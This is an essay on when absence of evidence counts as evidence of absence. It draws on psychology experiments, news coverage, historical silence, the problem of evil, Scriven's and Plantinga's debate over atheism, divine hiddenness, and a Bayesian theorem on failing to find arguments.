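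A search of the scientific literature does not draw on a closed list. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a 2026 review of compounds from liquorice as an aid in cancer treatment, therefore warns that "not identified by our search" does not mean "does not exist". It dates such statements, so that a reader can refute them with a single earlier paper. But it also states that two sets of clinical data did not report how long patients survived. That claim can be as certain as the traveller's conclusion about Hatfield, because anyone can read both sources from beginning to end.

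Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, accepts an argument from ignorance only if the relevant body of knowledge is closed and somebody has searched all of it. She thinks Paul Brown and his colleagues met both conditions in 1987, when they reported no evidence that scrapie could pass from sheep to humans. They had spent 15 years in France investigating both scrapie and the human brain disease it might have been causing, and had reviewed the world literature. British scientists later relied on this result when they assessed the risk from BSE, a similar disease of cattle. In 1996 the British government acknowledged that BSE had probably infected people. Brown's conclusion about scrapie may well still be right, but nobody had spent 15 years looking for the effects of BSE, and thorough knowledge of scrapie could not make up for that.

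Closure also comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine someone who asks whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic and hears that "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". This is worthless as evidence if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has, it means that Smith is coming. Suppose Smith was as likely to come as not, and people who are staying away reply as promptly as everyone else. When half of the staff have replied, the probability that he is coming is 67%, and when 90% have replied, it is 91%. Like the argument about ghosts, this one moves from a lack of denial to a positive conclusion, yet it can be almost as good as a direct answer.

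Some arguments from ignorance seem acceptable even though nobody would have found out if their conclusions were false. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* holds that theories of evidence cannot explain these arguments. The obvious examples come from courts. Tuzet (2015) separates what is true from what a court should treat as true. A jury that acquits for lack of proof has to treat the defendant as innocent, but jurors can do that while suspending judgement about what happened. The acquittal is therefore not an exception to the requirement of closure, which applies to someone who *believes* that the defendant didn't do it.

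### What people find convincing

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge these arguments roughly as probability theory recommends. The theory predicts that a positive finding will often be more convincing than a negative one. Suppose a laboratory test catches 70% of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a drug is equally likely to be toxic or safe, a bad result makes toxicity 93% probable, while a clean result makes safety only 76% probable. Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, the positive result is more convincing for any informative test that is better at clearing safe drugs than at catching toxic ones. They think such tests are common in practice. But the comparison depends on the starting odds. If only one drug in ten is toxic, a bad result from the same test makes toxicity 61% probable and a clean result makes safety 97% probable.

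Oaksford and Hahn gave people invented dialogues on two topics. The participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and 50 tests more convincing than one. They also considered how strongly the listener in the dialogue already believed the conclusion.

Hahn and colleagues then tested 73 students and staff at Cardiff University on four new topics. In one dialogue, Brenda tells Adam that privatising public transport is beneficial and names her source, and the participant rates from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should now be. The source's reliability made a large difference. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from an unreliable one, such as street interviews on television, averaged 3.21. The other effects were statistically significant but tiny. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, and ratings averaged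 4.47 when Adam had been "fairly convinced" beforehand and 4.32 when he had only "sort of believed" the claim.

This experiment may be weaker evidence about arguments from ignorance than it seems. In the negative version of the dialogue, Brenda argues that privatisation is *not* beneficial, apparently because her source said so. Her source would then have testified against the claim rather than said nothing about it.

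Their second experiment did include silent sources. It used 72 undergraduates and four topics: a book in a library catalogue, a stop in a train timetable, a procedure in a patient's hospital notes and a secret treaty in a newspaper archive. Each topic had four versions, and each student saw one version of each topic. For the treaty, a newspaper article said it existed, said it did not exist, did not say it existed, or did not say it did not exist. Silence was always less convincing than a statement that the thing existed. But the students did not dismiss the inference from "it doesn't say there isn't" to "there is", which is the form of the ghost argument, and rated it 3.36 out of 10 on average. For the library book it averaged 6.16, significantly higher than the 4.0 for the inference from "it doesn't say there is" to "there isn't".

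The library result makes sense if students expect a catalogue to tell them when a book is out. Hahn and colleagues chose the topics to differ in how complete the sources were, but did not ask the students how complete they thought each source was, so this explanation is a guess. An average of 3.36 is also above 0 but far from acceptance. The experiment does show that the students responded to more than an argument's form, since the same form did well for one source and badly for another.

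An absence should also count for more when it is more surprising. Hsu (2010), in *When something is missing*, gives the example of a man in a pub who only ever drinks light beer. No single drink shows that he avoids dark beer, so an observer has to notice that he never orders it. If people in the pub choose dark beer half of the time, five light beers in a row would happen by chance only 3% of the time, but if they choose it one time in ten, the same run would happen 59% of the time and mean very little. In two experiments reported in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), Hsu and colleagues varied how expected an absence was and asked people whether it was a coincidence or part of a pattern. The answers were consistent with a simple Bayesian model in which less probable absences stand out more.

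These experiments describe what people accept, but they don't show that people are right to accept it. The standard for that comes from probability theory and would be the same if every participant had failed to meet it. Hahn and colleagues use the ratings partly to check their own intuitions about which arguments are strong, which is sensible, but they and the participants can share a mistaken intuition. The results also mostly concern whether ratings differ in the right direction, and someone can correctly find 50 tests more convincing than one and still find both far too convincing.

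In two experiments by Schipper and Mazor, participants looked for letters in flickering visual noise and rated their confidence that a letter was present or absent. They believed that large letters were easier to see, but in this display they were better at seeing small ones. Their confidence that a letter was absent followed this mistaken belief rather than their actual ability. They reasoned correctly from "I would have seen it", but were wrong about what they would have seen. *The illusory perception of occluded space as empty* (2025) reports a related illusion in which people perceive the space behind an object as empty although they cannot see into it. The illusion is stronger when the object is small.

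### "I would have heard about it by now"

Nobody has told you today that the Eiffel Tower is still standing, and you probably believe that it is. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), calls this the "no news shortcut". A sports fan who worries that her team will trade its star player uses it too, when she reads nothing about a trade and concludes that he hasn't left. In earlier work Goldberg set out five conditions under which such a belief is reliable enough to be knowledge, provided it is also true. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, adopt the same conditions in a slightly different form. For the fan, they come to this:

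1. Some source that she relies on reports on her team.
2. The source would find out about a trade and report it correctly.
3. Enough time has passed for it to do so.
4. She has not come across any report of a trade.
5. If there had been a report, she would have come across it.

The first three conditions describe coverage, the degree to which a person's sources would have reported something if it were true. The fourth is the silence itself, and the fifth is that the fan was in a position to hear a report. If she has spent the week in a tent with no phone, she can't infer anything from having heard no news, however well the press covers her team.

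Goldberg illustrates a failure of coverage with a conversation with a well-informed friend. Goldberg mentioned that extreme global poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it by now if it were true. But poverty falls slowly and newspapers had written little about the decline, so the second condition failed. The friend was also using his newspaper's silence to reject Goldberg's report, which required more confidence in the newspaper's coverage than in Goldberg's word.

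People are often wrong about coverage in this way. Many still expect their local news to be as thorough as it was before so many local papers closed. Goldberg also describes a devoted viewer of Fox News who dismisses reliable reports about climate change because he hasn't seen them on Fox. He can't discover the problem by watching more Fox, because the channel leaves out the stories that would correct him.

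The philosopher Axel Gelfert, whose work Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss, adds that a news report must spread beyond whoever first made it, for instance from a reporter to a global agency, then to a national agency and a newspaper. If each of four steps passes on 90% of the important stories, only about 66% of them reach the reader.

Pedersen and Kallestrup express good coverage as a principle. Let $E(p)$ mean that a person has evidence for the claim $p$ through a source she relies on. In a well-covered field, for a high proportion of claims,

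$$E(p) \leftrightarrow p$$

In words, she has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. From this they derive a defence of the slogan that absence of evidence *is* evidence of absence. Suppose that the principle holds both for $p$ and for its negation, and that she has no evidence for $p$:

1. She does not have evidence for $p$.
2. She has evidence for $p$ if $p$ is true, so $p$ is not true.
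3. She has evidence for not-$p$ if not-$p$ is true, so she has evidence for not-$p$.

If the evidence in question is good enough to justify belief, then lacking it for $p$ means having it for not-$p$, and she is justified in denying $p$. The last step is odd because no newspaper reports that the Eiffel Tower did not collapse today, so the principle can hold for that claim only if the newspaper's silence counts as the evidence. Someone who already doubts that silence can be evidence will not accept this. But a reader who only wants to know whether to deny $p$ can stop at the second step, which requires only the assumption that she would have evidence for $p$ if it were true.

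The other half of the principle, that she has evidence for a claim *only* if it is true, rules out false reports. In December 2012 *Der Spiegel* accidentally published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who lived for another six years. Such an error weakens a report as evidence, but it doesn't make silence less informative.

The reliability of an argument from silence depends on how many of the claims are true, as well as on whether the source reports "a high proportion of claims". Suppose a newspaper reports 90% of the true stories in its field and no false ones. If 10 of 1,000 possible disasters have happened, the paper reports nine, and a reader who denies the other 991 will be right 99.9% of the time. Now take 1,000 surprising claims that friends make in conversation, half of them true. The paper does not report 550 of them, of which 50 are true, so a reader who denies all 550 will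 be right 91% of the time. If the paper reports only 20% of the true claims, as may be the case for slow changes in world poverty, a reader who denies the unreported ones will be right 56% of the time.

The same calculation suggests that the Eiffel Tower is a misleading example. If the paper reported only 20% of such disasters, a reader who saw no report and denied that one had happened would still be right more than 99% of the time, but she would have been right 99% of the time without opening the paper. Most of her confidence comes from knowing that towers rarely collapse. The success of the no-news shortcut in such cases is therefore poor evidence that it will work for claims that could easily be true.

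Pedersen and Kallestrup accept that some fields cannot satisfy their principle. Arithmetic is probably one, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms mathematicians could use for it leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. A mathematician who relied only on such axioms would sometimes have no proof of a true claim.

A reader can meet Goldberg's conditions without knowing it, just as a thermometer can be accurate without its owner having tested it. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, says that someone who independently knows that she would have known if things were otherwise is in a position to gain knowledge from ignorance. Such knowledge is a safer basis for the inference than a feeling that one would have heard. Goldberg's friend felt just as sure about poverty as the fan did about her team, but knowing what one's sources usually report can distinguish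 the two cases.

### Historians and silent documents

If a twelfth-century chronicle does not mention a battle, a historian can't wait for new reports. She has to decide whether the chronicler left the battle out or it never took place. The philosopher John Lange collected three conditions in 1966 for arguing from silence that an event did not happen, as Duncan (2012) reports in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked.

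A document that meets these conditions resembles the railway timetable. Few documents meet them fully, and Lange did not require it, since he thought the argument could only suggest a conclusion. He held that historians have to judge each case separately, and hoped that a historian and a "probability logician" would one day work out guidelines together. Timothy McGrew has since analysed the argument with Bayes' theorem in "The Argument from Silence" (2014).

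The arithmetic is the same as for fossils. Suppose a chronicler had an 80% chance of hearing about a battle, and a 50% chance of writing it down if he did. He would then mention a real battle 40% of the time, so his silence is only 1.7 times as likely if there was no battle as if there was one. If both chances were 95%, it would be about 10 times as likely. A historian who argues from the silence of *all* surviving records also has to allow for lost documents. Some sources also have reasons to leave things out. Official war reports omit defeats, and resistance groups avoid writing down their plans, so their silence is weak evidence even about events they knew well.

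Duncan's first example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". Someone has taken a racehorse from its stable at night, and Holmes infers from the silence of the stable's dog that the thief was no stranger. He also inferred the silence itself, from the fact that no one had mentioned any barking. Duncan lists several possibilities that Holmes never checks. The dog might have been asleep or busy eating, or the thief might have drugged it, as he did the stable boy. The people nearby might also have failed to notice the barking, or lied about it.

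Nobody in the story raises these objections, because of Holmes's authority. Duncan concludes that the best way to evaluate an argument from silence is by the speaker's authority and the audience's willingness to accept it. This explains why such arguments persuade people, but not when they are good. An expert on dogs is worth listening to because she knows how often a guard dog stays quiet when a stranger comes in. If she is wrong about that, her reputation doesn't make the dog's silence stronger evidence.

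His second example is Paul of Tarsus, whose letters from the 50s and early 60s are older than the gospels but contain little about the life of Jesus. Paul mentions the crucifixion, a last meal, a few teachings and appearances after the resurrection, but not the parables, miracles, virgin birth, trial, John the Baptist or Judas. Some scholars infer that Paul knew little about these things. Duncan points out that this inference assumes Paul would have mentioned them if he had known about them, and that nobody can quantify how likely that is.

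Paul's letters fit Lange's conditions badly. They survive, but Paul did not set out to list the events of Jesus's life. He was writing to particular congregations, often about their quarrels, and he mentions the last meal while discussing how the Corinthians behaved at their own meals. If they had behaved better, he might never have mentioned it, and historians might now argue that he had not heard of it. His silence on any single episode is therefore weak evidence that he did not know of it. His silence on so many of them is harder to dismiss, because some of the missing sayings and miracles would have helped him in his disputes. But if he did not usually argue from Jesus's life, that alone would explain all the omissions. And even if Paul did not know of an event, showing that it did not happen would take another argument.

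### Evils that nobody can justify

The philosopher William Rowe used an argument from ignorance in one of the best-known modern arguments against the existence of God. His 1979 paper describes a fawn that is terribly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would have prevented this unless he had a sufficient reason to allow it, such as a greater good that he could not achieve otherwise. Nobody can think of such a reason. Rowe inferred that there probably isn't one, and therefore that there is probably no such God.

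Stephen Wykstra objected in 1984 that Rowe was entitled to this step only if we would probably see the reason if there were one. Wykstra thought we wouldn't, because God's understanding would exceed ours at least as much as a parent's exceeds a one-month-old baby's. A baby who can't see why its parents let a doctor hurt it has no evidence that they lack a reason. In the terms used for newspapers, Wykstra's objection is that humans have very poor coverage of the reasons God might have.

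Rowe replied that the claim that God exists doesn't imply that his reasons would be beyond our understanding. God might have reasons that we could grasp, or bring about the greater good soon enough for us to see it. A believer who says that the reasons are beyond us is making a further claim, which Rowe thought needed its own support. (Whether a loving God would at least let people know that he exists is a separate argument, about divine hiddenness.) Wykstra's position may also cast doubt on ordinary moral judgments. If we can't tell whether the fawn's suffering serves some greater good, it isn't obvious how a passer-by with a bucket of water could be sure that he ought to put out the fire.

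In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, Kraay defends Rowe's premise that no good we know of would justify such evils, but not the inference Rowe draws from it. He reads Rowe as moving from having no evidence of a satisfactory theodicy, an explanation of why God would permit evil, to having evidence that there is none. Like Wykstra, he holds that this inference works only if it is reasonable to believe that we would probably know of such a theodicy if there were one. He grants that this belief gets modest initial support from the principle of credulity, which allows people to trust how things seem to them until they have a reason not to. He then rejects four more ambitious arguments for the belief and concludes that nobody has shown that Rowe's inference meets the condition.

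Kraay's conclusion does not establish that the condition fails, and the condition is also stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to lower her confidence. Suppose a person thinks it is 50% likely that, whether or not God exists, some good would justify the fawn's suffering. She also thinks that if there is such a good, there is a 30% chance that humanity would have discovered it. Our failure to find one should then lower her confidence to about 41%. This gives her some evidence that no such good exists, but she should still suspend judgement. To reach 10%, she would have to think we had an 89% chance of discovering it. If we are to God as a baby is to its parents, that chance is close to zero and her confidence should stay at about 50%.

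## Whether unsupported existence claims should be denied

Wykstra and Kraay hold that our failure to find a reason for the fawn's suffering counts against God's existence only if we would probably have found a reason if there were one. Some atheists defend a simpler rule, that we should deny an existence claim if there is no evidence for it, without first asking what evidence to expect.

### Santa Claus and green goblins

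Scriven's principle is that one should deny an existence claim that has no evidence for it, rather than leave it open. The philosopher Michael Scriven applied it to God in *Primary Philosophy* (1966): "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence." By atheism he meant the belief that there is no God, and he thought that an atheist did not need to prove it. He compared God to Santa Claus. As Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion* summarises the argument, children find Santa plausible until they realise that there isn't the slightest evidence for him. They then conclude that he isn't real, without trying to disprove his existence or suspending judgement about it.

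Scriven divided claims into four classes. A claim is provable if undoubted evidence clearly requires it, and well founded if it is the best explanation of the evidence. It is disprovable if it implies something definitely false. It is wholly unfounded if it has neither evidence nor any "general considerations in its favor". He thought it irrational to take a wholly unfounded claim seriously, so he allowed agnosticism only about claims that have some support but not enough.

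This makes much depend on whether a claim has a little evidence or none. Scriven replied that even a little support for a supernatural being would have to be of very high quality, since "little" does not mean "dubious". But a small amount of good evidence still has a small effect. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises a claim's probability from 1% to about 1.5%, which is no reason to stop denying it. The same evidence would raise a probability of 50% to 60%, but someone who started at 50% had no obvious reason to deny the claim in the first place. The starting probability therefore matters more than whether there is a little evidence or none.

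The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson gave a similar argument in *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays* (1971). He argued that God does not exist on the grounds that theists have only poor reasons for saying that he does. He thought people argue in the same way against the Loch Ness Monster and green goblins, and that a "proof" that there are no green goblins is normally just the fact that nobody has a good reason to think there are any. *What's Wrong with God* (1998) extends his view and holds that theism is not even a contender, like the many groundless hypotheses that no sane person would consider. But one can leave a hypothesis out of consideration without believing it false, as most people do with hypotheses about storms on Jupiter.

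The examples also help Scriven and Hanson less than they seem to. Loch Ness is a small place for a large animal, and people have searched it without finding one, which already justifies denying the monster. There is also evidence against Santa Claus, since parents buy the presents and reindeer can't fly. McGinn says in *Why I am an Atheist* that we would find someone who insisted on agnosticism about Santa "a bit nutty". This is surely right, but it does not follow that we deny Santa merely because there is no evidence for him.

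### The "no arguments" argument

The philosopher Gary Gutting gave the name "no arguments argument" to the reasoning that Scriven and Hanson share. In the version discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If nobody has a good reason to believe that God exists, that is itself a good reason to believe that he does not.
2. Nobody has a good reason to believe that God exists.
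3. So there is a good reason to believe that God does not exist.

The argument concludes only that there is a good reason for atheism, but nothing outweighs that reason if nobody has a good reason to believe in God. The argument directly threatens one kind of agnosticism, the thesis that there is no good reason either to believe in God or to deny that he exists. If the first premise is true, this thesis contradicts itself, because having no good reason to believe would be a good reason to deny.

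Many believers reject the second premise. Scriven supports it by criticising the traditional proofs of God's existence, and treats "the failure of all the arguments" as the failure of all the evidence. But an argument can fail as proof and still provide evidence, just as a fingerprint can be evidence that a suspect broke into a house without proving it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga accepts that the traditional arguments, taken singly or together, do not prove that God exists, but says in *Reason and Belief in God* that this leaves open whether they provide enough evidence for reasonable belief.

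The first premise is more interesting for epistemology because it would apply to anything that might exist. Even some atheists doubt it. Copan, in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism*, cites the atheist philosopher Kai Nielsen as accepting that the failure of the arguments for God would not show that atheism is true. The premise is also easy to confuse with a weaker one. The University of Notre Dame's *The evidentialist objection to belief in God* separates arguments that we should believe there is no God from arguments that we should merely not believe in God. Like Clifford's rule, the weaker premise leaves room for suspending judgement.

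### Coins and stars

Scriven's defenders need a general principle to support the first premise. The simplest would be that a lack of grounds for any claim is a good reason to deny it. But before a coin is tossed, nobody has a reason to expect heads or a reason to expect tails, so by this principle we should deny both claims and believe that the coin will land neither way.

Plantinga makes the same point with the number of stars, in remarks quoted by The Secular Frontier's *Plantinga on the Alleged “Irrationality” of Atheism* (2014). Nobody has good evidence that the number is even, but nobody concludes that it is odd. Plantinga thinks we should be agnostic about it. He says that if the arguments for God fail, their failure might likewise be a good ground for agnosticism, but not for atheism.

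Defenders therefore restrict the principle to claims that something exists. Robert McLaughlin, who came up with the example of the hippogriff on the fifth planet of the Vega system, defended this restriction in 1984 as a version of Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should not assume more things than necessary. "The coin will land heads" is not a claim that something exists, so the restricted principle does not apply to it.

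However, many claims are easy to turn into existence claims. Suppose the coin has landed and somebody has covered it with a cup. "There is a coin lying heads up under the cup" and "There is a coin lying tails up under the cup" are both existence claims, and we have no more reason to believe one than the other. If we deny both, we have to conclude that there is no coin under the cup, although we saw the cup go over it.

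Scriven can reply that, by his own definition, a claim is wholly unfounded only if no general considerations favour it. We know that coins land heads about half of the time, so "There is a coin under the cup with heads up" is not wholly unfounded, and he doesn't have to deny it. But this reply greatly weakens the principle, which now applies only to claims that our general knowledge doesn't make even moderately likely. We may well be right to deny such claims when no evidence turns up, but only because they were improbable to begin with. Anyone who wants to use the principle against God would first have to show that God's existence is improbable in the same way.

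The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has considered several versions of the argument that add conditions of this kind, according to the University of Notre Dame. Under one version, we should deny a thing if nobody has a reason to believe in it and its existence is highly improbable. Under another, the second condition is that the thing would be very different from anything we know by experience. Van Inwagen thinks none of them yields a good argument for atheism. The first version is a hard rule to fault, but the improbability provides nearly all the justification for denial.

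### Does Scriven treat belief and denial equally?

Plantinga's main charge against Scriven is that he holds belief and denial to different standards. Scriven thinks that if we have no evidence that God exists, we must believe that he doesn't, but he doesn't accept the reverse rule that we must believe in God if we have no evidence against his existence. He couldn't consistently accept both rules, because a person with no evidence either way would then have to believe both that God exists and that he doesn't. Plantinga asks what justifies the difference. A theist could just as well say that we must believe in God if the arguments for atheism fail. Until Scriven gives a reason, Plantinga regards his demand as "merely arbitrary intellectual imperialism".

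Scriven gave a reason in a footnote. He thought that failed attempts to prove that something exists support the claim that it doesn't, but that failed attempts to disprove its existence don't make its existence plausible. This view has some merit, since a failed search is the normal evidence that there are no black swans, and it would be unreasonable to demand a specimen to show that they don't exist.

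But this difference concerns how people find evidence for the two kinds of claim, not which kind to accept when nobody has been able to look. A naturalist who has never left her study has neither found a black swan nor searched for one without success.

Plantinga also asks why positive existence claims should start out less credible than negative ones. He notes that the reverse is true on a theory of probability held by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and many of his followers. "There are no black swans" is equivalent to "Everything is something other than a black swan", and universal claims of this kind have a prior probability of zero on Carnap's theory. An example makes this less strange. Suppose each of 10,000 objects independently has one chance in a thousand of being blue. The probability that none of them is blue is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%. With infinitely many objects it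 would be zero, so the probability that something is blue would be one before anyone looked.

Plantinga admits that this goes too far. The argument gives no support to hippogriffs, since nobody knows that each planet has even a tiny fixed chance of containing one. But it shows that "There is an $X$" isn't improbable merely because of its form. Such a claim may be very likely if $X$ is a common sort of thing and there are many places where one could exist.

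Plantinga also argues that Scriven's principle leads to an absurd result even when it applies only to existence claims. Suppose that all the arguments for and against God's existence fail. Now consider the claim that there is at least one human being whom God did not create.

1. This is a positive existence claim, so Scriven's principle tells us to deny it if it has no evidence.
2. If God exists, he must have created every human being. (Plantinga allows anyone who doubts this to build it into the definition of God.)
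3. So any good argument for the existence of an uncreated human being would also be a good argument against God.
4. All the arguments against God fail, so there is no good argument for an uncreated human being.
5. By Scriven's principle, we must believe that God created every human being.
6. All the arguments for God fail as well, so by the same principle we must believe that there is no God.

We would have to believe that God does not exist and that he made us all.

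Scriven could reply that his principle should be applied to God first. If the lack of evidence for God is a good reason to deny him, then not every argument against God has failed. We also know that human beings exist, and if there is no God, he did not create them. That would be a good argument for uncreated human beings, so we would have no reason to deny them. This reply avoids the contradiction, but it needs a reason for beginning with God, because someone who began with uncreated human beings would reach the opposite conclusion.

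A natural reason is that God would be an addition to the things we already know about, while an uncreated human being would only be a familiar thing with a particular history. The same restriction excludes the coin under the cup, because we already know that the coin exists and are only asking which way up it is. So the most defensible version of Scriven's principle is that we should deny unsupported claims that something exists beyond the things we already know about.

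### Morris's condition

Intelligent life in a distant galaxy would be something new, but our lack of evidence seems as poor a reason to deny that it exists as it was with the storm on Jupiter.

In 1985 the philosopher Thomas Morris proposed that we should deny an unsupported existence claim only if we reasonably believe that we are in a good epistemic position with respect to it. We are in a good position if we would have, or would most likely have, any evidence or arguments that existed in favour of the claim. A man under a tin roof is in a good position to tell whether it is raining, because he would hear it, but nobody is in a good position to tell whether a distant galaxy contains intelligent life. Morris thought that we are also in no good position to judge whether God exists, because that is a metaphysical claim. If he is right, the failure of the arguments for God does not justify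 atheism.

Taken literally, Morris's definition doesn't require that a claim's truth would probably have produced evidence. A historian who has read every surviving document about Paris in 1500 would know if any of them supported the claim that the population at noon on the first day of the year was even. She is in a good position by Morris's definition, but she shouldn't conclude that the number was odd, because an even number would have left no more trace than an odd one. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if its truth would probably have produced evidence *and* the person would probably have come across it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines these two conditions when it considers restricting the principle to claims whose truth would lead us to expect grounds for believing them.

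The philosopher Michael Martin kept them apart in 1990. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism*, Martin held that a person is justified in believing that a thing does not exist if five conditions hold:

1. All the available evidence that people have offered for it is inadequate.
2. It is the sort of thing that we would presume to leave adequate evidence if it existed.
3. People have made serious efforts to defeat this presumption, and have failed.
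4. Somebody has thoroughly examined the area where the evidence would appear.
5. There are no acceptable beneficial reasons to believe in it.

The last condition is irrelevant to whether a claim is true, since a belief that comforts a soldier before a battle is no more probable for doing so. The other four are a careful version of Morris's condition. Unlike Morris, Martin thought that God satisfies them, because God would show himself in some way that we could detect.

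### Leprechauns and the Greek gods

P. J. McGrath objected that Morris's condition would force us to be agnostic about almost every supernatural being anyone has ever thought of. McGrath knew of no good reason to believe in the gods of Greece and Rome, or in elves, hobgoblins and leprechauns, but there was also no guarantee that evidence of them would have reached him if they existed.

*Default Agnosticism* answers that Morris required only that we would be likely to have evidence, not that we would be guaranteed to have it. We probably would have evidence of the Greek gods if they existed, because in the stories they live on a mountain that people can climb, father children with mortals and take sides in wars. Leprechauns are harder to judge because folklore makes them good at hiding, but Ireland is not very large, and a population of them would have had to escape notice there for centuries.

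How likely the evidence must be for its absence to justify denial depends on a person's initial confidence that the being exists. As with the reasons for the fawn's suffering, someone who starts at 50% can't deny that a being exists merely because she would more likely than not have had evidence of it if it did.

The answer doesn't work for every creature. If McLaughlin's hippogriff existed, we would have no evidence of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines invisible, undetectable elves with sticky shoes, who are responsible for gravity. We wouldn't expect evidence of them either. Under Morris's condition, we should therefore suspend judgement about both. *Default Agnosticism* reports the proposal that we accept this. It describes such agnosticism as hard to believe in, and suggests that either the condition is wrong or Scriven and Hanson were right.

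Another possibility is that Morris's condition describes one good reason for denial, but not the only one. A lack of evidence can move someone from being undecided to denying a claim if the condition holds. Otherwise, it leaves the claim's probability about where it was, which may already have been very low. Someone who gives the hippogriff one chance in a billion of existing doesn't have to search the Vega system before denying that it exists. This would explain why we can deny that the hippogriff exists while leaving open whether there is intelligent life in distant galaxies, although we have searched for neither in a way that could have succeeded.

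### A God who would make himself known

An atheist who accepts Morris's condition can still use the "no arguments" argument if she can show that God would probably have given us convincing evidence of his existence. This makes it an argument from divine hiddenness, which takes the lack of such evidence as a reason to think there is no God.

J. N. Findlay gave an unusual argument of this sort in 1948. He thought a being worthy of worship would have to exist necessarily, so that its existence would be a conceptual truth we could discover by thinking alone. If there were such a being, the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the concept of God, ought to succeed. Most philosophers think it fails, so Findlay concluded that there is no God. But a necessary truth can be very hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem was true throughout the three and a half centuries in which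 mathematicians failed to prove it.

Other versions appeal to what God would want. J. L. Schellenberg argued in 1993 that a God who loved us would want a relationship with each of us and would know how to make himself known. But some people consider the evidence carefully, look for more, and through no fault of their own still do not believe. Schellenberg takes this as a strong indication that there is no such God. In a later parable, he imagines a small child with amnesia, lost in a dangerous rainforest, who calls for its mother for days and gets no answer. He asks whether the child should even consider that it has a loving mother who hears it and could come but chooses not to.

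Drange (1993), in *The Argument from Non-Belief*, argues that if God existed, he would not permit as much disbelief as there is in the world. A later version of the argument relies on the claims that God could bring people to believe in him, wants them to believe, wants nothing else more, and is not irrational. If these claims were true, far more people would believe in him than actually do.

The claim that God wants nothing more is the easiest to doubt. Perhaps he prefers that people come to love and trust him freely, or wants to keep them from obeying merely out of fear of punishment. Defenders of the hiddenness argument reply that, according to religious tradition, God revealed himself to Moses, Muhammad and the disciples of Jesus without taking away their freedom, and that even Satan, who knew God existed, was able to rebel. Plantinga similarly notes, for a different purpose, that the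 devils in the Epistle of James believe that God exists but do not believe *in* him, since they neither trust him nor accept his purposes. If this is right, evidence that settled God's existence would still leave people free to reject him.

The reply is good against these particular explanations, at least for someone who accepts the stories. But Wykstra's objection to Rowe also applies here. If God's reasons for permitting a fawn to suffer may be beyond us, so may his reasons for hiding. Someone who accepts Wykstra's comparison with a baby and its parents can't be very confident that God would have made himself known. We have more reason to find his silence surprising if, like Rowe, we reject the comparison.

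The hiddenness argument therefore requires much more of an atheist than Scriven did. She has to defend a view about what God would do, not just show that the arguments for God fail. Her conclusion is also narrower, because it applies only to a god who would want us to know of him. Drange accepts that his argument does not rule out every god. A creator who took no interest in human beings would have no reason to send them evidence, so our lack of it would not count against his existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of conclusion local atheism, the denial of one sort of God, as opposed to global atheism, the denial of every sort.

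### Looking for arguments and finding none

People can search for arguments as well as for physical evidence like the fossils in Sober's example. In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can lower the claim's probability. They adapt earlier work on physics by Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, who showed that a theory can gain support when scientists try hard to find an alternative and fail.

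Let $H$ be the claim, and let $F$ be the fact that a person has not yet found a good argument for it. Some number $i$ of good arguments for $H$ exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Write $y_i$ for the probability that the number is $i$, $h_i$ for the probability of $H$ if it is, and $f_i$ for the probability that she would have found none of them. Eva and Hartmann assume four things:

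1. She is not certain how many good arguments there are, so every $y_i$ is less than 1.
2. The more good arguments there are, the more probable $H$ is, so $h_i$ rises with $i$.
3. The more there are, the less likely she is to have found none, so $f_i$ falls as $i$ rises.
4. Once the number is fixed, whether she has found one makes no further difference to the probability of $H$.

The theorem says that $F$ then lowers the probability of $H$, provided that for at least two numbers $i < j$ that she thinks possible, $h_i < h_j$ and $f_i > f_j$. (The 2017 preprint prints $i > j$ here, which must be a slip, because it contradicts the second and third conditions.) The reason is easiest to see from an identity that follows from the fourth condition:

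$$P(H)\,P(F) - P(H \text{ and } F) = \sum_{i<j} y_i\, y_j\, (h_j - h_i)(f_i - f_j)$$

No term on the right can be negative, and at least one is positive. So $P(H \text{ and } F)$ is smaller than $P(H)\,P(F)$, and dividing both by $P(F)$ gives $P(H \mid F) < P(H)$.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there are no good arguments for $H$ and that there are two. The probability of $H$ is 0.2 if there are none and 0.6 if there are two, so her initial probability for $H$ is 0.40. If there are none, she is certain to have found none, and if there are two, there is a 50% chance that she has missed both.

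Out of 100 such cases, 50 have no good arguments, and $H$ is true in 10 of these. The other 50 have two each, but she finds neither in 25 of them, and $H$ is true in 15 of those 25. So she finds nothing in 75 cases, and $H$ is true in 25 of them. Her failure should lower the probability of $H$ from 0.40 to 0.33.

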